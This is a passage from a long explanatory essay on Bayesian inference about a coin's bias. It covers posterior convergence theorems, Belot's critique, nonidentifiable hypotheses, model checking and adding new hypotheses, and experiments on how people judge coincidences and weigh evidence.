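David Freedman proved in 1963 that when each trial has a finite number of possible results, the posterior concentrates on the true probabilities if and only if the prior gives some weight to every region around them, however small. A uniform prior meets this condition whatever the coin's true bias. Even with a two-headed coin, the posterior concentrates ever closer to a bias of 1, although that exact value always has zero probability.

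The *Bernstein–von Mises theorem* describes the shape of the posterior as it narrows. It applies to smoothly varying models with a fixed, finite number of unknowns, when the true value isn't at the edge of its range and the prior density is continuous and positive around it. The posterior then comes to look like a bell curve, centred on the best-fitting value and with a width that doesn't depend on the prior. For a coin, the standard deviation is

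√(b(1 − b)/n)

where b is the bias and n is the number of tosses. After 1,900 heads in 2,000 tosses it is about half a percentage point, so we can be 95 percent sure that the bias lies between 94 and 96 percent. After 19 heads in 20, the same formula gives a range from 85 to 105 percent, which is impossible. Twenty tosses are too few for the approximation when the bias is so near its limit.

Quadrupling the number of tosses halves the width of the range that probably contains a coin's bias. A newer version of the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry calculates such ranges for a warped coin, treating every bias as equally probable beforehand. After 72 heads in 100 tosses, there is about a 96 percent probability that the bias is between 63 and 81 percent. After 720 heads in 1,000 tosses, there is a similar probability that it is between 69 and 75 percent.

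### When people start with different priors

The same entry shows how far a large sample can overcome a disagreement about priors. Suppose 62 percent of a sample of 12,800 have some characteristic. A person might begin by thinking that some values outside the range from 59.5 to 64.5 percent are ten million times as probable as values inside it. The sample would still leave them at least 94 percent sure that the true share is in that range.

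David Blackwell and Lester Dubins proved a more general result about agreement in 1962. It requires that two people's priors "do not assign probability zero to different events", as *Essays on Learning and Induction* puts it. If both then update on the same observations, each is certain that their forecasts will merge, not only for the next toss but for the entire future.

Forecasters who start with different priors can take a long time to agree. After 1,900 heads in 2,000 tosses, a forecaster who started with 1,000 imaginary heads and 1,000 imaginary tails still estimates the probability of heads at more than 22 percentage points below the estimate of one who started with a uniform prior. If the same proportion continues for 200,000 tosses, their estimates will be 94.6 and 95.0 percent.

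Ann, who is certain that the coin is fair, and Ben, who thinks every bias equally probable, don't meet the condition. Ann is sure that the long-run share of heads will be exactly half, and Ben gives that a probability of zero. If the true bias is 0.95, Ann will keep giving heads a 50 percent chance while Ben's forecast approaches 95 percent. If the coin is fair, their forecasts for the near future, such as the next toss, will converge, but Ben will still give zero probability to a long-run share of exactly half.

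Two people who both ruled out the true hypothesis can also come to agree on a false one. Because the theorem is about what people expect to observe, two people can eventually make identical forecasts while one attributes the results to the coin and the other to the tosser.

### Failures with very large sets of hypotheses

Suppose someone counts how many heads come before each tail instead of recording each toss. The count can be 0, 1, 2 or any larger number. If the tosses are independent and have a constant bias, that bias determines the probability of every count. But a cautious observer might not assume this, and might allow any set of probabilities for the counts. There are then infinitely many unknowns, and giving some initial weight to every region of possibilities no longer guarantees that belief will concentrate around the true probabilities.

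*Bayesian Orgulity* (Belot 2013) recounts a result from Freedman's 1963 paper. For any two hypotheses about a process with infinitely many possible results, there is a prior that gives weight to every region around the first hypothesis, yet leads a person to become more and more certain of the second when the first is true. In 1965 Freedman showed that, in a certain mathematical sense, most priors over the hypotheses about such a process fail for most of those hypotheses.

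A hypothesis can match the true probabilities almost exactly for every count up to a million and still give longer runs of heads far too little probability. Such runs are rare, but each one counts so heavily against the hypothesis that its Kullback–Leibler divergence from the truth can be large or even infinite. If all the prior weight near the truth is on hypotheses like this, one that looks much further away can end up with more posterior probability.

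In 1986 Persi Diaconis and Freedman showed that an estimate can fail to converge on the true value even in a problem that looks ordinary. The problem is to estimate a quantity from repeated measurements when the errors are known to be symmetrical but the shape of their distribution is unknown. Under one standard kind of prior over shapes, and for some true shapes, the estimate keeps swinging between two wrong values however many measurements are taken.

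The usual remedy is a condition that Lorraine Schwartz published in 1965. For every positive level, however small, the prior must give some weight to the set of hypotheses whose divergence from the truth is below that level. If it does, and if tests can distinguish the truth from hypotheses further away, the posterior concentrates correctly. *On the frequentist validity of Bayesian limits* (2016) observes that later researchers extended Schwartz's theorem to many more cases but kept this condition essentially unchanged. It also describes models in which no prior can meet the condition.

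This is not a problem for someone estimating a single bias, but it shows that a prior is not safe merely because it leaves every possibility open. Assumptions such as a constant bias make learning possible by limiting what there is to learn.

### Belot's charge of overconfidence

The philosopher Gordon Belot thinks the convergence theorems are an embarrassment for Bayesians. His argument concerns questions about an endless series that no finite part of the series could settle.

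Suppose Dora wants to know whether a coin will ever stop landing tails. She thinks two possibilities are equally likely: the coin is fair, so tails will keep turning up, or it will at some point stick on heads forever. If it does stick, she thinks the probability is 1/2 that it is stuck from the start, 1/4 that it sticks after one ordinary toss, 1/8 after two, and so on.

Suppose the coin lands tails on tosses 1, 10, 100, 1,000 and so on, and heads on all the others. By the ninth toss, Dora is 99 percent sure that tails will stop. The tail on the tenth cuts this to 0.1 percent. By the ninety-ninth toss she is almost certain again, and the hundredth shows that she was wrong. She will go back and forth like this forever, even though before the first toss she gave a probability of zero to all the sequences that would cause this.

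Dora could add this sequence to her list, but others would still defeat her. Belot proves that the same is true of every prior that remains open-minded on such a question, meaning that, whatever the results so far, some further run could persuade the person of either answer. He also proves that the sequences that defeat an open-minded person are "typical" in a sense that mathematicians use for infinite sets. Suppose two players take turns adding a block of results, of any length, to a growing sequence. The second player can always make the sequence one that defeats Dora, whatever the first player does. Yet Dora must be certain that she won't meet such a sequence. Belot thinks it is reasonable to admit that one might be fooled in the long run, and that a theory of rationality shouldn't forbid admitting it.

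Several philosophers and statisticians have replied. In *Bayesian Convergence to the Truth and the Metaphysics of Possible Worlds*, Huttegger (2015) argues that the worry largely goes away if we treat the theorems as being about large but finite numbers of observations. For example, Dora can easily find out whether there will be a tail among the first million tosses. In the later *Rethinking Convergence to the Truth*, Huttegger (2022) accepts that finite evidence may never settle some hypotheses, and proposes a nonstandard theory of probability that can express this.

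Others change the rules that Dora must follow. Weatherson (2015), in *For Bayesians, rational modesty requires imprecision*, thinks that Belot's argument succeeds against people who give every statement an exact probability, but doesn't straightforwardly apply to people who use ranges of probabilities. Adam Elga suggests giving up *countable additivity*, the rule that the probability of an infinite list of separate possibilities is the sum of their individual probabilities. Without this rule, Dora could give each possible sticking point a probability of zero and still think that the coin might stick. The convergence theorem would no longer apply to her, and she could admit that she might fail.

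Cisewski, Kadane and colleagues (2018) argue in *Standards for Modest Bayesian Credences* that Belot's standard of modesty defeats itself, because following it requires extreme opinions about matters such as the long-run share of heads. Zaffora Blando gives an example in *Pride and Probability*. A fair coin is certain to produce a sequence in which the share of heads settles at one half, but such sequences are not typical in Belot's sense. If Dora must take typical sequences seriously, she must also take seriously the idea that a fair coin's share of heads will never settle down.

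That seems to me a strong objection to using this kind of typicality as a guide to what we should expect, but it is still odd to be certain of success at a task like Dora's. Zaffora Blando shows that the oddity is limited. For several natural classes of question, convergence to the truth is typical in Belot's sense, and the Bayesian is also certain of it. One example is whether a tail will ever appear, which the first tail settles. More complicated classes always include questions for which convergence isn't typical. Belot himself counts finding a coin's bias among the easy problems.

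### Hypotheses that no run can separate

A more serious limit for our purposes is that observations can't distinguish between hypotheses that predict them equally well. Suppose the coin lands on a table, where extra weight can affect the result. A weighted coin might then give 95 percent heads, and so might a skilled tosser with an ordinary coin. Every toss has the same probability under both hypotheses, so every likelihood ratio is 1 and the divergence between the hypotheses is zero. A million tosses would make the posterior for the bias extremely narrow, but if the odds favored the skilled tosser 3 to 1 before the first toss, they would still be 3 to 1 after the last.

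Statisticians call such hypotheses *nonidentifiable*. Belot gives the example of someone who hears only the results of coin tosses and must infer both which way the coin is biased and whether it is a nickel, a dime or a quarter. The results will reveal the bias, but never the kind of coin. Doob's theorem excludes these cases by requiring that any two hypotheses make different predictions about something observable.

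Repeating the original experiment, even a million times, could not distinguish a weighted coin from a skilled tosser, because the two explanations differ only in their predictions for tosses of a kind nobody has made yet. If a stranger tosses the same coin onto the same table, we should expect 95 percent heads if the weight is responsible and 50 percent if the tosser is. Ten such tosses will provide an average of 21 decibels of evidence for the true cause if it is the weight, and 36 if it is the tosser.

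We could also keep the tosser and change the coin. The two swaps together can reveal a cause that neither could reveal alone. If the stranger gets 50 percent heads with the suspicious coin, and the original tosser gets 50 percent with an ordinary one, the effect may depend on having both the original tosser and the suspicious coin, as when a trick works only with a specially made coin.

But that result could also mean that the tosser knew we were testing them and stopped cheating. If they toss an ordinary coin honestly, we may wrongly blame the coin they were using before. Swapping in the stranger is safer, because the stranger has no trick to hide. In general, the likelihoods for a test must account for how the people involved will react to it.

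### Choosing the next test

With two hypotheses, the best next test is the one with the largest divergence between their predictions. With more than two, we can use a measure that the statistician Dennis Lindley proposed in 1956. We first average the hypotheses' predictions, weighting each hypothesis by its current probability. We then calculate the divergence of that average from each hypothesis's own prediction, and average those divergences with the same weights. The result is the information we can expect from the test.

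Suppose there is a 60 percent probability that the tosser is responsible for the heads, a 20 percent probability that the coin is, and a 20 percent probability that a device in the tabletop is turning over any coin that lands on it. The middle columns of the table show the chance of heads under each hypothesis.

| Next test | Coin | Tosser | Table | Expected information per toss (decibels) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
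| Repeat the original tosses | 95% | 95% | 95% | 0 |
| A stranger tosses the coin | 95% | 50% | 95% | 0.57 |
| The tosser uses an ordinary coin | 50% | 95% | 95% | 0.47 |
| Move to another table | 95% | 95% | 50% | 0.47 |

The 0.57 is a weighted average of two divergences. The average prediction for the stranger's first toss is 0.4 × 95 + 0.6 × 50, or 68 percent heads. A prediction of 95 percent diverges from that average by 0.98 decibels and a prediction of 50 percent by 0.30, and 0.4 × 0.98 + 0.6 × 0.30 is 0.57.

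The stranger's toss is the most informative because it divides the probability most evenly, 60 percent to 40. If we had been 95 percent sure that the tosser was responsible, we would have learned much less from it, since we would already have known roughly what to expect.

The best test changes as the results come in. If the stranger gets ten heads in ten tosses, the probability that the original tosser was responsible falls from 60 percent to about 0.2 percent. The coin and the table are then almost equally probable explanations. Another stranger's toss on the same table wouldn't help distinguish between them, so the best test is now to toss the coin on another table.

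The effort an observation takes also matters, and another toss often reveals little for that effort. Anyone who suspects that a coin has two heads can find out in a second by turning it over.

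## Detecting that every listed explanation is wrong

Suppose a coin alternates between heads and tails for 100 tosses. Anyone watching can predict toss 101, but a reasoner who considers only fixed biases as explanations will grow more confident that the coin is fair.

Suppose the reasoner starts with even odds between a fair coin and a coin with an unknown constant bias, and considers every value of that bias equally likely.

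| Alternating tosses so far | Probability that the coin is fair |
|---|---|
| 0 | 50% |
| 10 | 73% |
| 20 | 79% |
| 100 | 89% |
| 1,000 | 96% |

In every row, the forecast for the next toss is 50 percent. If the bias is fixed, the order of the tosses doesn't affect their probability, so the calculation uses only the number of heads, and 50 heads in 100 tosses is the expected result for a fair coin. The rising probability of fairness therefore looks like successful learning to someone who hasn't listed strict alternation as a possibility. If it had been listed, there would be 298 decibels of evidence for it over the fair coin after 100 tosses.

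### The least bad hypothesis wins

Belief concentrates on the true hypothesis if it is on the list. Berk (1966), in *Limiting Behavior of Posterior Distributions when the Model is Incorrect*, showed that if it isn't, belief still concentrates under certain conditions, but on whichever listed hypotheses have the smallest Kullback–Leibler divergence from the true process. Kleijn and van der Vaart (2006), in *Misspecification in infinite-dimensional Bayesian statistics*, extended the result to models with infinitely many unknowns and worked out how fast belief concentrates.

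To see why, take two false hypotheses whose divergences from the true process are D₁ and D₂ decibels per observation. Each observation changes the odds of the first against the second by an average of

**D₂ − D₁**

because the true probabilities appear in both divergences and cancel. The closer hypothesis therefore gains without limit, even if it is a very bad description of the process.

In the alternating series, the fair-coin hypothesis diverges from the truth by 3.01 decibels per toss, and the hypothesis of a 0.75 bias by 3.63. After 100 tosses, the evidence favors the fair coin over the 0.75 bias by 62 decibels, or about 1.8 million to 1, even though the fair-coin hypothesis predicts each toss no better than blind guessing.

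Two hypotheses can be equally close to the truth. Suppose a coin is fair, but the only biases on the list are 40 and 60 percent heads. Each head adds 1.8 decibels to the odds on 60 percent, and each tail subtracts the same amount. After 10,000 tosses, having 100 more heads than tails would be unremarkable, yet it would add 176 decibels to those odds. The reasoner will be practically certain of one wrong bias for a long time, then of the other, and will never settle. Berk's paper includes an example in which belief never converges.

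Berk and Kleijn and van der Vaart assume independent observations, so their results don't strictly cover the alternating coin. *Dynamics of Bayesian Updating with Dependent Data and Misspecified Models* (Shalizi, 2009) proves similar results for dependent observations. We can picture its main example as a clerk who tosses a fair coin and writes down each tail once but each head twice, so that heads always appear in blocks of even length. Suppose a reasoner's list contains every rule that predicts the next result from some fixed number of recent ones. None of these rules is exactly right, because once a block of heads is longer than that number, the rule gives the same prediction whether the count of heads so far is odd or even. But rules that use more results come closer and closer to the truth. With a suitable prior, the reasoner's forecasts approach those of someone who knows what the clerk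 is doing, even though every hypothesis on the list is false.

A list that omits the truth may be nearly harmless or nearly useless, depending partly on the question. Kleijn and van der Vaart show that, under their conditions, someone fitting a curve to scattered measurements can find the right curve even after wrongly assuming that the errors follow a bell curve. With the alternating coin, the reasoner is right about the long-run share of heads but can't usefully predict the next toss. Gelman and Shalizi (2010), in *Philosophy and the practice of Bayesian statistics*, warn that the hypothesis closest to the truth in Kullback–Leibler divergence may give wrong values for whatever a scientist wants to know, and may not even give the best predictions.

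### Checks that need no rival

Since the posterior probabilities can't reveal that every listed hypothesis is wrong, we have to compare the favoured hypothesis with the data directly. We choose a feature of the data, work out which values the hypothesis would often produce for it, and check whether the actual value is among them.

For the alternating coin, a good feature is the number of *runs*, or unbroken stretches of the same result. HHTH has three. The number of runs is one more than the number of times the result changes. In 100 tosses there are 99 places where it could change, and with a fair coin it does so half the time, independently at each place. The expected number of runs is therefore 1 + 99/2 = 50.5, and the standard deviation is √99/2, or about 5. About 95 percent of the time, a fair coin gives between 41 and 60 runs. The alternating series has 100, about ten standard deviations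 above the expected number. A fair coin would produce that many runs about once in 6 × 10²⁹ attempts.

Other features would have missed the problem.

| Feature of 100 tosses | Fair coin | Alternating series |
|---|---|---|
| Heads | 50, give or take 5 | 50 |
| Heads in the first 50 tosses | 25, give or take 3.5 | 25 |
| Runs | 50.5, give or take 5 | 100 |
| Longest run | About 7, give or take 2 | 1 |

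If the favoured hypothesis contains an unknown bias, we can draw a bias from the posterior, simulate 100 tosses with it, count the runs, and repeat this many times. Statisticians call this a *posterior predictive check*. For the alternating series, the simulations average about 50 runs and hardly ever exceed 70. The number of heads would be a poor feature to check, because we have already used it to estimate the bias, so the simulations are bound to give about the right number.

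Passing a check means little if almost any data would have passed. Our 20 tosses, with 19 heads and a tail on the seventh, contain three runs, close to the average of 2.8 that a bias of 0.95 predicts. But a single tail always gives three runs unless it comes first or last, so this check could hardly have failed. Gelman and Shalizi borrow the philosopher Deborah Mayo's standard that passing a check should increase our trust in a hypothesis only if the check would probably have exposed an error.

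They also describe how checking helped in research on American voting. The first model assumed that income affected votes equally in every state. Graphs of the survey answers showed that this model didn't fit, so the researchers let the effect vary by state. They then found that rich and poor voters differ much more in poor states such as Mississippi than in rich ones such as Connecticut. The researchers never calculated the probability that either model was true.

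### Whether a failed check is evidence

Statisticians disagree about what a failed check means when nobody has offered a better hypothesis. George Box argued that Bayesian updating estimates a model's unknowns but does not criticise the model, which is a separate task. Gelman and Shalizi agree, and describe checking as a necessary non-Bayesian step.

They mainly argue that updating only moves probability among the listed explanations, and nobody can list them all. Adding a catch-all doesn't solve this, since it has no definite likelihood. Yet scientists find out that their theories are wrong before they have replacements. At the start of the twentieth century, physicists knew that Newtonian physics had trouble with the orbit of Mercury, the photoelectric effect and several other things. They could see that some part of it would have to change, although they didn't yet have relativity or quantum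 mechanics.

By contrast, the statistician Mark Schervish wrote in a 1995 textbook that testing a hypothesis without a rival has no role in the Bayesian framework. He thought that if we are willing to consider a hypothesis that isn't on the list, we should add it and update. Lynn gives the example in *Hempel’s Joke* of 20 heads in a row, which become evidence against a fair coin only when we add another hypothesis, such as a coin with two heads.

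That argument describes updating correctly, but it doesn't show that updating is the only way to learn that something is wrong. A more troubling objection is that every sequence has some extreme feature, so a determined critic can always choose a check that it fails. Kruschke (2013), in *Posterior predictive checks can and should be Bayesian*, demonstrates this with 50 artificial data points that follow a curve, with some outliers. A straight line visibly fits them badly. But when he measured the curvature using two points at the ends and two in the middle, the straight-line model produced curvature at least as large as the data's 11.6 percent of the time, so it passed by the usual 5 percent standard. He then fitted the kind of curve that had generated the data, looked for something odd in the result, and invented a measure of "torsion" among the outliers. The true model failed that check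 at 3.2 percent.

Kruschke still thinks that looking for patterns a model has missed is an important way to escape from a bad list of explanations. But he wants the analyst to expand the model to include the suspected pattern and then estimate it. When he added a curvature term to the straight line, the estimate was clearly above zero. If somebody built a model with torsion, a sceptical prior and the extra unknowns would count against it, whereas an invented measure carries no such penalty.

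The same problem arises with coins. Someone who tries 20 unrelated checks on a fair coin, each with a 5 percent chance of failing, has a 64 percent chance of finding at least one failure. Even a single check, not picked from many, can overstate the evidence against a fair coin. Suppose 100 tosses contain 61 runs. A fair coin would give a number of runs at least this far from the average only about 4 percent of the time. A rival explanation is that the coin changes sides from one toss to the next with some unknown probability, every value being equally likely. This explanation makes the sequence only about 1.2 times as probable as a fair coin does, so the 61 runs are almost no evidence of alternation. Gelman and Shalizi accept that figures like the 4 percent can drastically overstate the evidence against a hypothesis.

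None of these objections applies to the alternating series. Even someone who ran a million checks would not expect a one in 6 × 10²⁹ result by chance, and the same rival now beats the fair coin by 278 decibels.

In practice, the two sides recommend similar things. Gelman (2014), in *Discussion with Sander Greenland on posterior predictive checks*, explains that researchers check models they like and already know to be false, to find the faults and improve the models. Kruschke's advice is similar. The two sides still differ about someone who sees 100 runs and can't think of any way for a coin to alternate. Gelman and Shalizi would tell this person to stop trusting the fair coin, and that is surely right. Their opponents can answer that the person is relying on a vague rival hypothesis that *something* makes the tosses depend on each other, much as Baras argued about striking patterns. On either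 view, the failed check doesn't predict the next toss. To predict heads on toss 101, the person needs a hypothesis about what comes after tails.

### Adding a hypothesis after seeing the data

Under ordinary updating, a hypothesis missing from the list has probability zero and keeps it forever. Philosophers call the difficulty of adding such a hypothesis later the *problem of new theories*. A related puzzle is the *problem of old evidence*, which Clark Glymour raised in 1980. Once we have updated on some data, their probability is 1 and updating on them again changes nothing, so it is hard to explain how they could support a theory we have only just thought of.

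*New theory about old evidence* (Wenmackers and Romeijn, 2016) illustrates both problems with a food inspector who tests five dishes from a restaurant for salmonella. She assumes that each dish has a 1 percent chance of infection if the kitchen follows the rules and 20 percent if it doesn't. All five test positive. Only then does she wonder whether her test strips were contaminated and would turn positive on anything.

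Their solution is to reserve some probability for the catch-all from the start and give the new hypothesis part of it. The odds between the old hypotheses stay the same. Economists who study *growing awareness*, the discovery of possibilities a person hadn't considered, have proposed a similar rule called "reverse Bayesianism".

Suppose the inspector had reserved 1 percent of her probability for the catch-all and divided the rest equally between the two kinds of kitchen. The five positive tests favour the careless kitchen over the careful one by 3.2 million to 1. She now assigns a tenth of the reserve, or 0.1 percent, to contaminated strips.

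| Hypothesis | Prior | Probability of five positives | Product |
|---|---|---|---|
| Careful kitchen | 49.5% | 1 in 10 billion | Almost 0 |
| Careless kitchen | 49.5% | 0.00032 | 0.00016 |
| Contaminated strips | 0.1% | 1 | 0.001 |

Contaminated strips are now about six times as likely as a careless kitchen. The odds between the kitchens are still 3.2 million to 1, but they matter much less.

The new hypothesis can have a prior probability of at most 1 percent, the amount assigned to the catch-all. Within that limit, the inspector should give contaminated strips the probability she would have given them before she ordered anything. If she gave them 50 percent because the five positives make them look likely, she would be counting those tests twice.

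The philosopher John Earman called this procedure "shaving off". His two reservations were that later theories get smaller and smaller shares of the reserve, and that a small deduction from a reserve seems a poor description of a scientific revolution. Wenmackers and Romeijn avoid the shrinking shares by never giving the catch-all a definite probability. But Sterkenburg and de Heide (2021), in *On the truth-convergence of open-minded Bayesianism*, reply that if the reserve has no definite size, it is unclear how it limits what a new hypothesis can take.

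### Stopping the list from growing to fit the run

That limit matters because somebody can always invent a hypothesis that fits the past results. Suppose a fair coin has given 30 mixed results, and someone proposes that it was bound to produce exactly those 30 and will now land heads forever. If we give this hypothesis a 20 percent probability, our forecast of heads on the next toss rises from 50 to 60 percent. A tail soon refutes it, but then someone proposes another hypothesis that fits all the results, including the tail. If this continues, our forecast never settles at 50 percent, even though the fair coin was on the list from the start. Sterkenburg and de Heide prove that none of Wenmackers and Romeijn's versions guarantees convergence to the truth, and they identify an endless supply of such hypotheses as the general threat.

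One remedy is to give a new hypothesis no credit for old data, by treating it as if it had assigned the past observations the same probability that the reasoner did. The hypothesis then starts with only its share of the reserved probability, and only new observations can raise it. The shares of all new hypotheses together can't exceed the reserved probability.

Suppose that after toss 100 we think of strict alternation and give it a probability of 1 in 1,000, with nearly all the rest on the fair coin. Its odds relative to the fair coin start at about −30 decibels and rise by 3 decibels with each further toss that alternates. The two explanations are about level after ten such tosses, and strict alternation is ahead by about 1,000 to 1 after 20, so we lose very little by ignoring the first 100 tosses.

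This rule also makes new hypotheses unlikely to overtake a true one. If the coin is fair and the reserve is 1 percent, the chance that the new hypotheses together ever become more probable than the fair coin is only about 1 percent, no matter how many hypotheses people propose. For the same reason, a tosser is unlikely to reach a large likelihood ratio by choosing when to stop.

The drawback is greater when new data are hard to get. By this rule, the inspector would have to test more dishes before she could favour the explanation that the strips are contaminated, which seems unnecessarily strict. Astronomers had known about the oddity in Mercury's orbit for over half a century when Einstein's theory accounted for it in 1915, and it would be strange to say that explaining it gave the theory no support.

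In these cases, unlike the others, nobody could have adjusted the hypothesis much to fit the data. "The strips turn positive on anything" has no adjustable parts, and the inspector could have written it down before seeing the results. We can reasonably give such a hypothesis full credit for old evidence, after allowing for other simple hypotheses that we would have accepted just as readily. A hypothesis that specifies 30 mixed results one by one should get no credit for them.

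Flexible hypotheses need particular care because they are hard to rule out. *Should you believe that this coin is fair?* compares a fair coin with one whose bias drifts by an unknown amount. If the rival coin had a known, fixed bias, the chance of mistaking a fair coin for a biased one would fall exponentially with the number of tosses, but with the drifting rival it falls roughly in inverse proportion to the fourth root of that number. If only about a tenth of the sequences we meet are random and each bias lasts for about ten tosses, we would still misjudge a fair coin about a quarter of the time after 10,000 tosses.

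When we can toss the coin again, we should first write down the new hypothesis and what it predicts. When we can't, we can set aside part of the record before looking at it. If we notice the alternation in the first 20 tosses, we can test it on the other 80. If those all alternate too, they provide 241 decibels of evidence for the alternating hypothesis over a fair coin.

The new hypothesis should also allow for some error. A single repeated result would refute strict alternation, even after a thousand alternating tosses. The hypothesis that the coin *usually* changes sides would still fit the results, and would predict the next toss far better than the hypothesis that the coin is fair.

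## How well people make this inference

People who hear about 19 heads in 20 tosses usually form an opinion without listing hypotheses or adding up decibels. Psychologists and economists have compared such opinions with the correct answers since the 1960s. They find that people are fairly good at judging which results are more suspicious, but poor at judging how much a result should change their minds.

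### The same numbers in two stories

Griffiths tested his comparison of psychics and rats on 101 Stanford students, who saw the results of eight experiments with 100 trials each. Some students read that the experiments tested psychic power over a coin, and others read that they tested the drug on pregnant rats. Both groups saw the same numbers of heads or males: 47, 51, 55, 59, 63, 70, 87 and 99. About half the students labelled each result "just a coincidence" or "compelling evidence", and the rest rated how likely it was that the powers or the drug worked.

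Fewer students chose "coincidence" as the counts rose, but the drop came at much lower counts for the rats than for the coin. Students treated 63 males about the same as 87 heads, and 70 males about the same as 99 heads. The higher the other students' ratings, the smaller the share of "coincidence" verdicts (a correlation of −0.98), as Griffiths's definition of a coincidence predicts.

Griffiths assumed that the students judged the likelihoods correctly and worked backwards from their answers to their priors. In the group that chose between coincidence and evidence, the median prior was 1 in 2,500 for psychic powers and 23 percent for the drug. The group that gave ratings had similar medians, about 1 in 900 and 20 percent. Griffiths and Joshua Tenenbaum later published this line of work in the journal Cognition as *From mere coincidences to meaningful discoveries* (2007).

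These priors are less precise than they look. By the formula for an unknown bias, 70 heads in 100 favour a biased process by about 430 to 1, and 87 heads by about 1.8 trillion to 1. A student who switched from "coincidence" to "evidence" between those results could have had prior odds anywhere in that range. Students who suspected a trick coin also had no suitable label. They might have rejected psychic powers after 87 heads without believing in a coincidence, as Jaynes did with Mrs Stewart's telepathy.

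Griffiths tested the assumption about likelihoods separately. He asked 93 students to imagine meeting groups of people and to rate how big a coincidence their birthdays were. Four people born on 3 August scored higher than four born on the 17th of different months, who scored higher than four born in January. This order is right because the first pattern allows one date, the second 12 and the third 31, and a pattern that allows fewer dates is less likely to occur by chance. Across 14 sets of birthdays, the students' ranking correlated at 0.92 with the ranking by likelihood ratio.

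During the Second World War, many Londoners believed that German flying bombs were landing in clusters. R. D. Clarke later examined where 537 of them had fallen in south London and found that chance explained the pattern. In Griffiths's study, another 235 students rated maps of where bombs had fallen. They knew that the bombs were equally likely to fall anywhere, but their ratings still put the maps in almost exactly the same order as the likelihood ratios, with a correlation of 0.97.

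Griffiths concludes that people judge the evidence for a surprising hypothesis well and go wrong mainly in their priors. However, he had to choose which birthday patterns his model counted and how much weight to give them, and these choices helped it fit. The model was also clearly wrong in one case. It predicted that a longer list of unrelated birthdays would seem less of a coincidence, but students rated longer lists as more of a coincidence. When Griffiths asked 73 more students to explain their ratings, 23 said that the dates were suspiciously evenly spread.

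### Surprise in infants

Small children have had little time to learn what usually causes what. Griffiths suggests they are right to take coincidences seriously, because the events around them often have causes they haven't discovered yet.

Sim and Xu (2013), in *Infants’ Early Understanding of Coincidences*, tested 40 eight-month-olds. Half watched an experimenter shake a box of six differently coloured balls, let one fall out, and put it back. She did this four times in each trial. In one trial the same colour came out every time, and in another all four colours were different. Any exact sequence of four colours had a probability of 1 in 1,296. The infants looked for an average of 13.7 seconds after the repeated colour and 10.2 seconds after the different ones.

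For the other 20 infants, the experimenter took the balls from her pocket. These infants looked longer at four different colours (16.0 seconds) than at four balls of one colour (10.1 seconds), so a liking for repetition can't explain the first result. Still, we can't tell whether the infants in the first result suspected something about the box or only noticed that one type of result is rare. Four balls of one colour come up once in 216 sets of four, while four different colours come up more than a quarter of the time.

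In a second experiment, 15 thirteen-month-olds could play with two boxes, one of which had kept producing the same colour. Sim and Xu report that the infants preferred to explore that box, which is a sensible way to look for a hidden condition.

### How far people change their minds

Edwards, a psychologist who pioneered this research, illustrated the typical error with two urns of poker chips. One is 70 percent red and the other 70 percent blue. Somebody picks an urn at random and draws 12 chips, eight red and four blue. Most people put the chance that the urn is the mostly red one at 70 or 80 percent, but the correct answer is 97 percent.

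Each red chip adds 3.7 decibels of evidence for the mostly red urn, and each blue chip subtracts the same amount. With four more red chips than blue, the total is 14.7 decibels. Someone who answers 70 percent has moved only 3.7 decibels, as if they had seen a single red chip.

People tend to revise their beliefs less than the evidence warrants, which psychologists call *conservatism*. Benjamin (2019), in *Errors in probabilistic reasoning and judgment biases*, pooled 147 results from 14 papers in which both possibilities were equally likely at the start. For each decibel of evidence, people's answers moved by an average of only 0.20 decibels, or 0.38 in experiments that paid for accuracy. After a single observation, they moved by about 70 percent of the correct amount, and the shortfall grows with sample size.

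One reason is that people pay more attention to the proportions in a sample than to its size. Benjamin describes an experiment by Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky with two decks of cards. Two-thirds of the cards in deck A had a particular mark, compared with one-third in deck B. Different groups saw samples of different sizes, but two-thirds of the cards in each sample had the mark.

| Marked cards in the sample | Correct probability of deck A | Median answer |
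|---|---|---|
| 4 of 6 | 80% | 68% |
| 8 of 12 | 94% | 70% |
| 40 of 60 | 99.9999% | 70% |

Many people may have just reported the share of marked cards. Benjamin considers this result extreme, since people in other experiments do take some account of sample size. But Jonathan Evans and A. E. Dusoir found a similar preference when they asked students whether 8 heads and 2 tails or 70 heads and 30 tails was stronger evidence that a coin was biased towards heads. In comparisons like this, more than two-thirds chose the more lopsided sample. By the formula for an unknown bias, 8 heads in 10 favour bias by about 2 to 1, and 70 in 100 by about 430 to 1.

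Dale Griffin and Tversky distinguished between the strength of evidence, meaning how lopsided a sample is, and its weight, which depends on the number of observations. They gave students 12 problems in which each observation had a 60 percent chance of pointing to the right answer. The samples ranged from 3 to 33 observations. In these problems, 3 out of 3 and 10 out of 17 are equally good evidence, because in both samples one side has three more observations than the other. Griffin and Tversky found that people relied too much on strength and too little on weight.

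### Weak evidence

Most of these experiments used fairly strong evidence. Augenblick, Lazarus and Thaler (2021), in *Overinference from Weak Signals and Underinference from Strong Signals*, reviewed more than 500 sets of experimental conditions that Benjamin had listed. In every set, a single observation had at least a 60 percent chance of pointing to the right answer.

They therefore tested weaker evidence on 500 people online. A computer chose a green or a purple deck at random and drew one card from it. In an easy version, diamonds might make up 90 percent of the green deck and 10 percent of the purple deck, while in a hard version the shares might be 51 and 49 percent. Participants changed their estimates of which deck had been chosen too little after strong evidence and too much after weak evidence. The switch from too much to too little came when the larger share of diamonds was about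 64 percent.

If we measure the strength of a card by the natural logarithm of its likelihood ratio, their results fit the formula

**perceived strength = 0.88 × (true strength)⁰·⁷⁶**

which gives these answers:

| Correct probability | Answer from the fitted formula |
|---|---|
| 50.5% | 51.1% |
| 55% | 56.5% |
| 64% | 64% |
| 90% | 83% |
| 95% | 88% |

People treated the weakest cards as about twice as informative as they were, though the errors at the top of the table look small. When Augenblick and colleagues let participants buy cards before guessing, the participants bought too many weak cards and too few strong ones.

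The same pattern appeared in over five million sports bets. The odds moved too much early in a game, when news is usually weak evidence of who will win, and too little near the end. This evidence is less direct because the researchers had to use the time left in the game to estimate how strong the news was.

The crossing point of 64 percent equals 2.5 decibels of evidence, slightly less than the evidence one head gives that a coin is two-headed rather than fair. One head is much weaker evidence of a slight bias, so someone watching for a slight bias may overreact to each head as it lands but underreact to a long record of flips.

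### Expecting the next result

People make different errors when they already know a device is random. In a survey Benjamin reports, a representative sample of Germans estimated the chance of heads after TTTHTHHH. Sixty percent correctly answered 50 percent, 21 percent gave a lower figure and 9 percent a higher one. In experiments by Benjamin, Don Moore and Matthew Rabin, most answers were also correct, but the gambler's fallacy lowered the average estimate after nine heads to between 32 and 37 percent.

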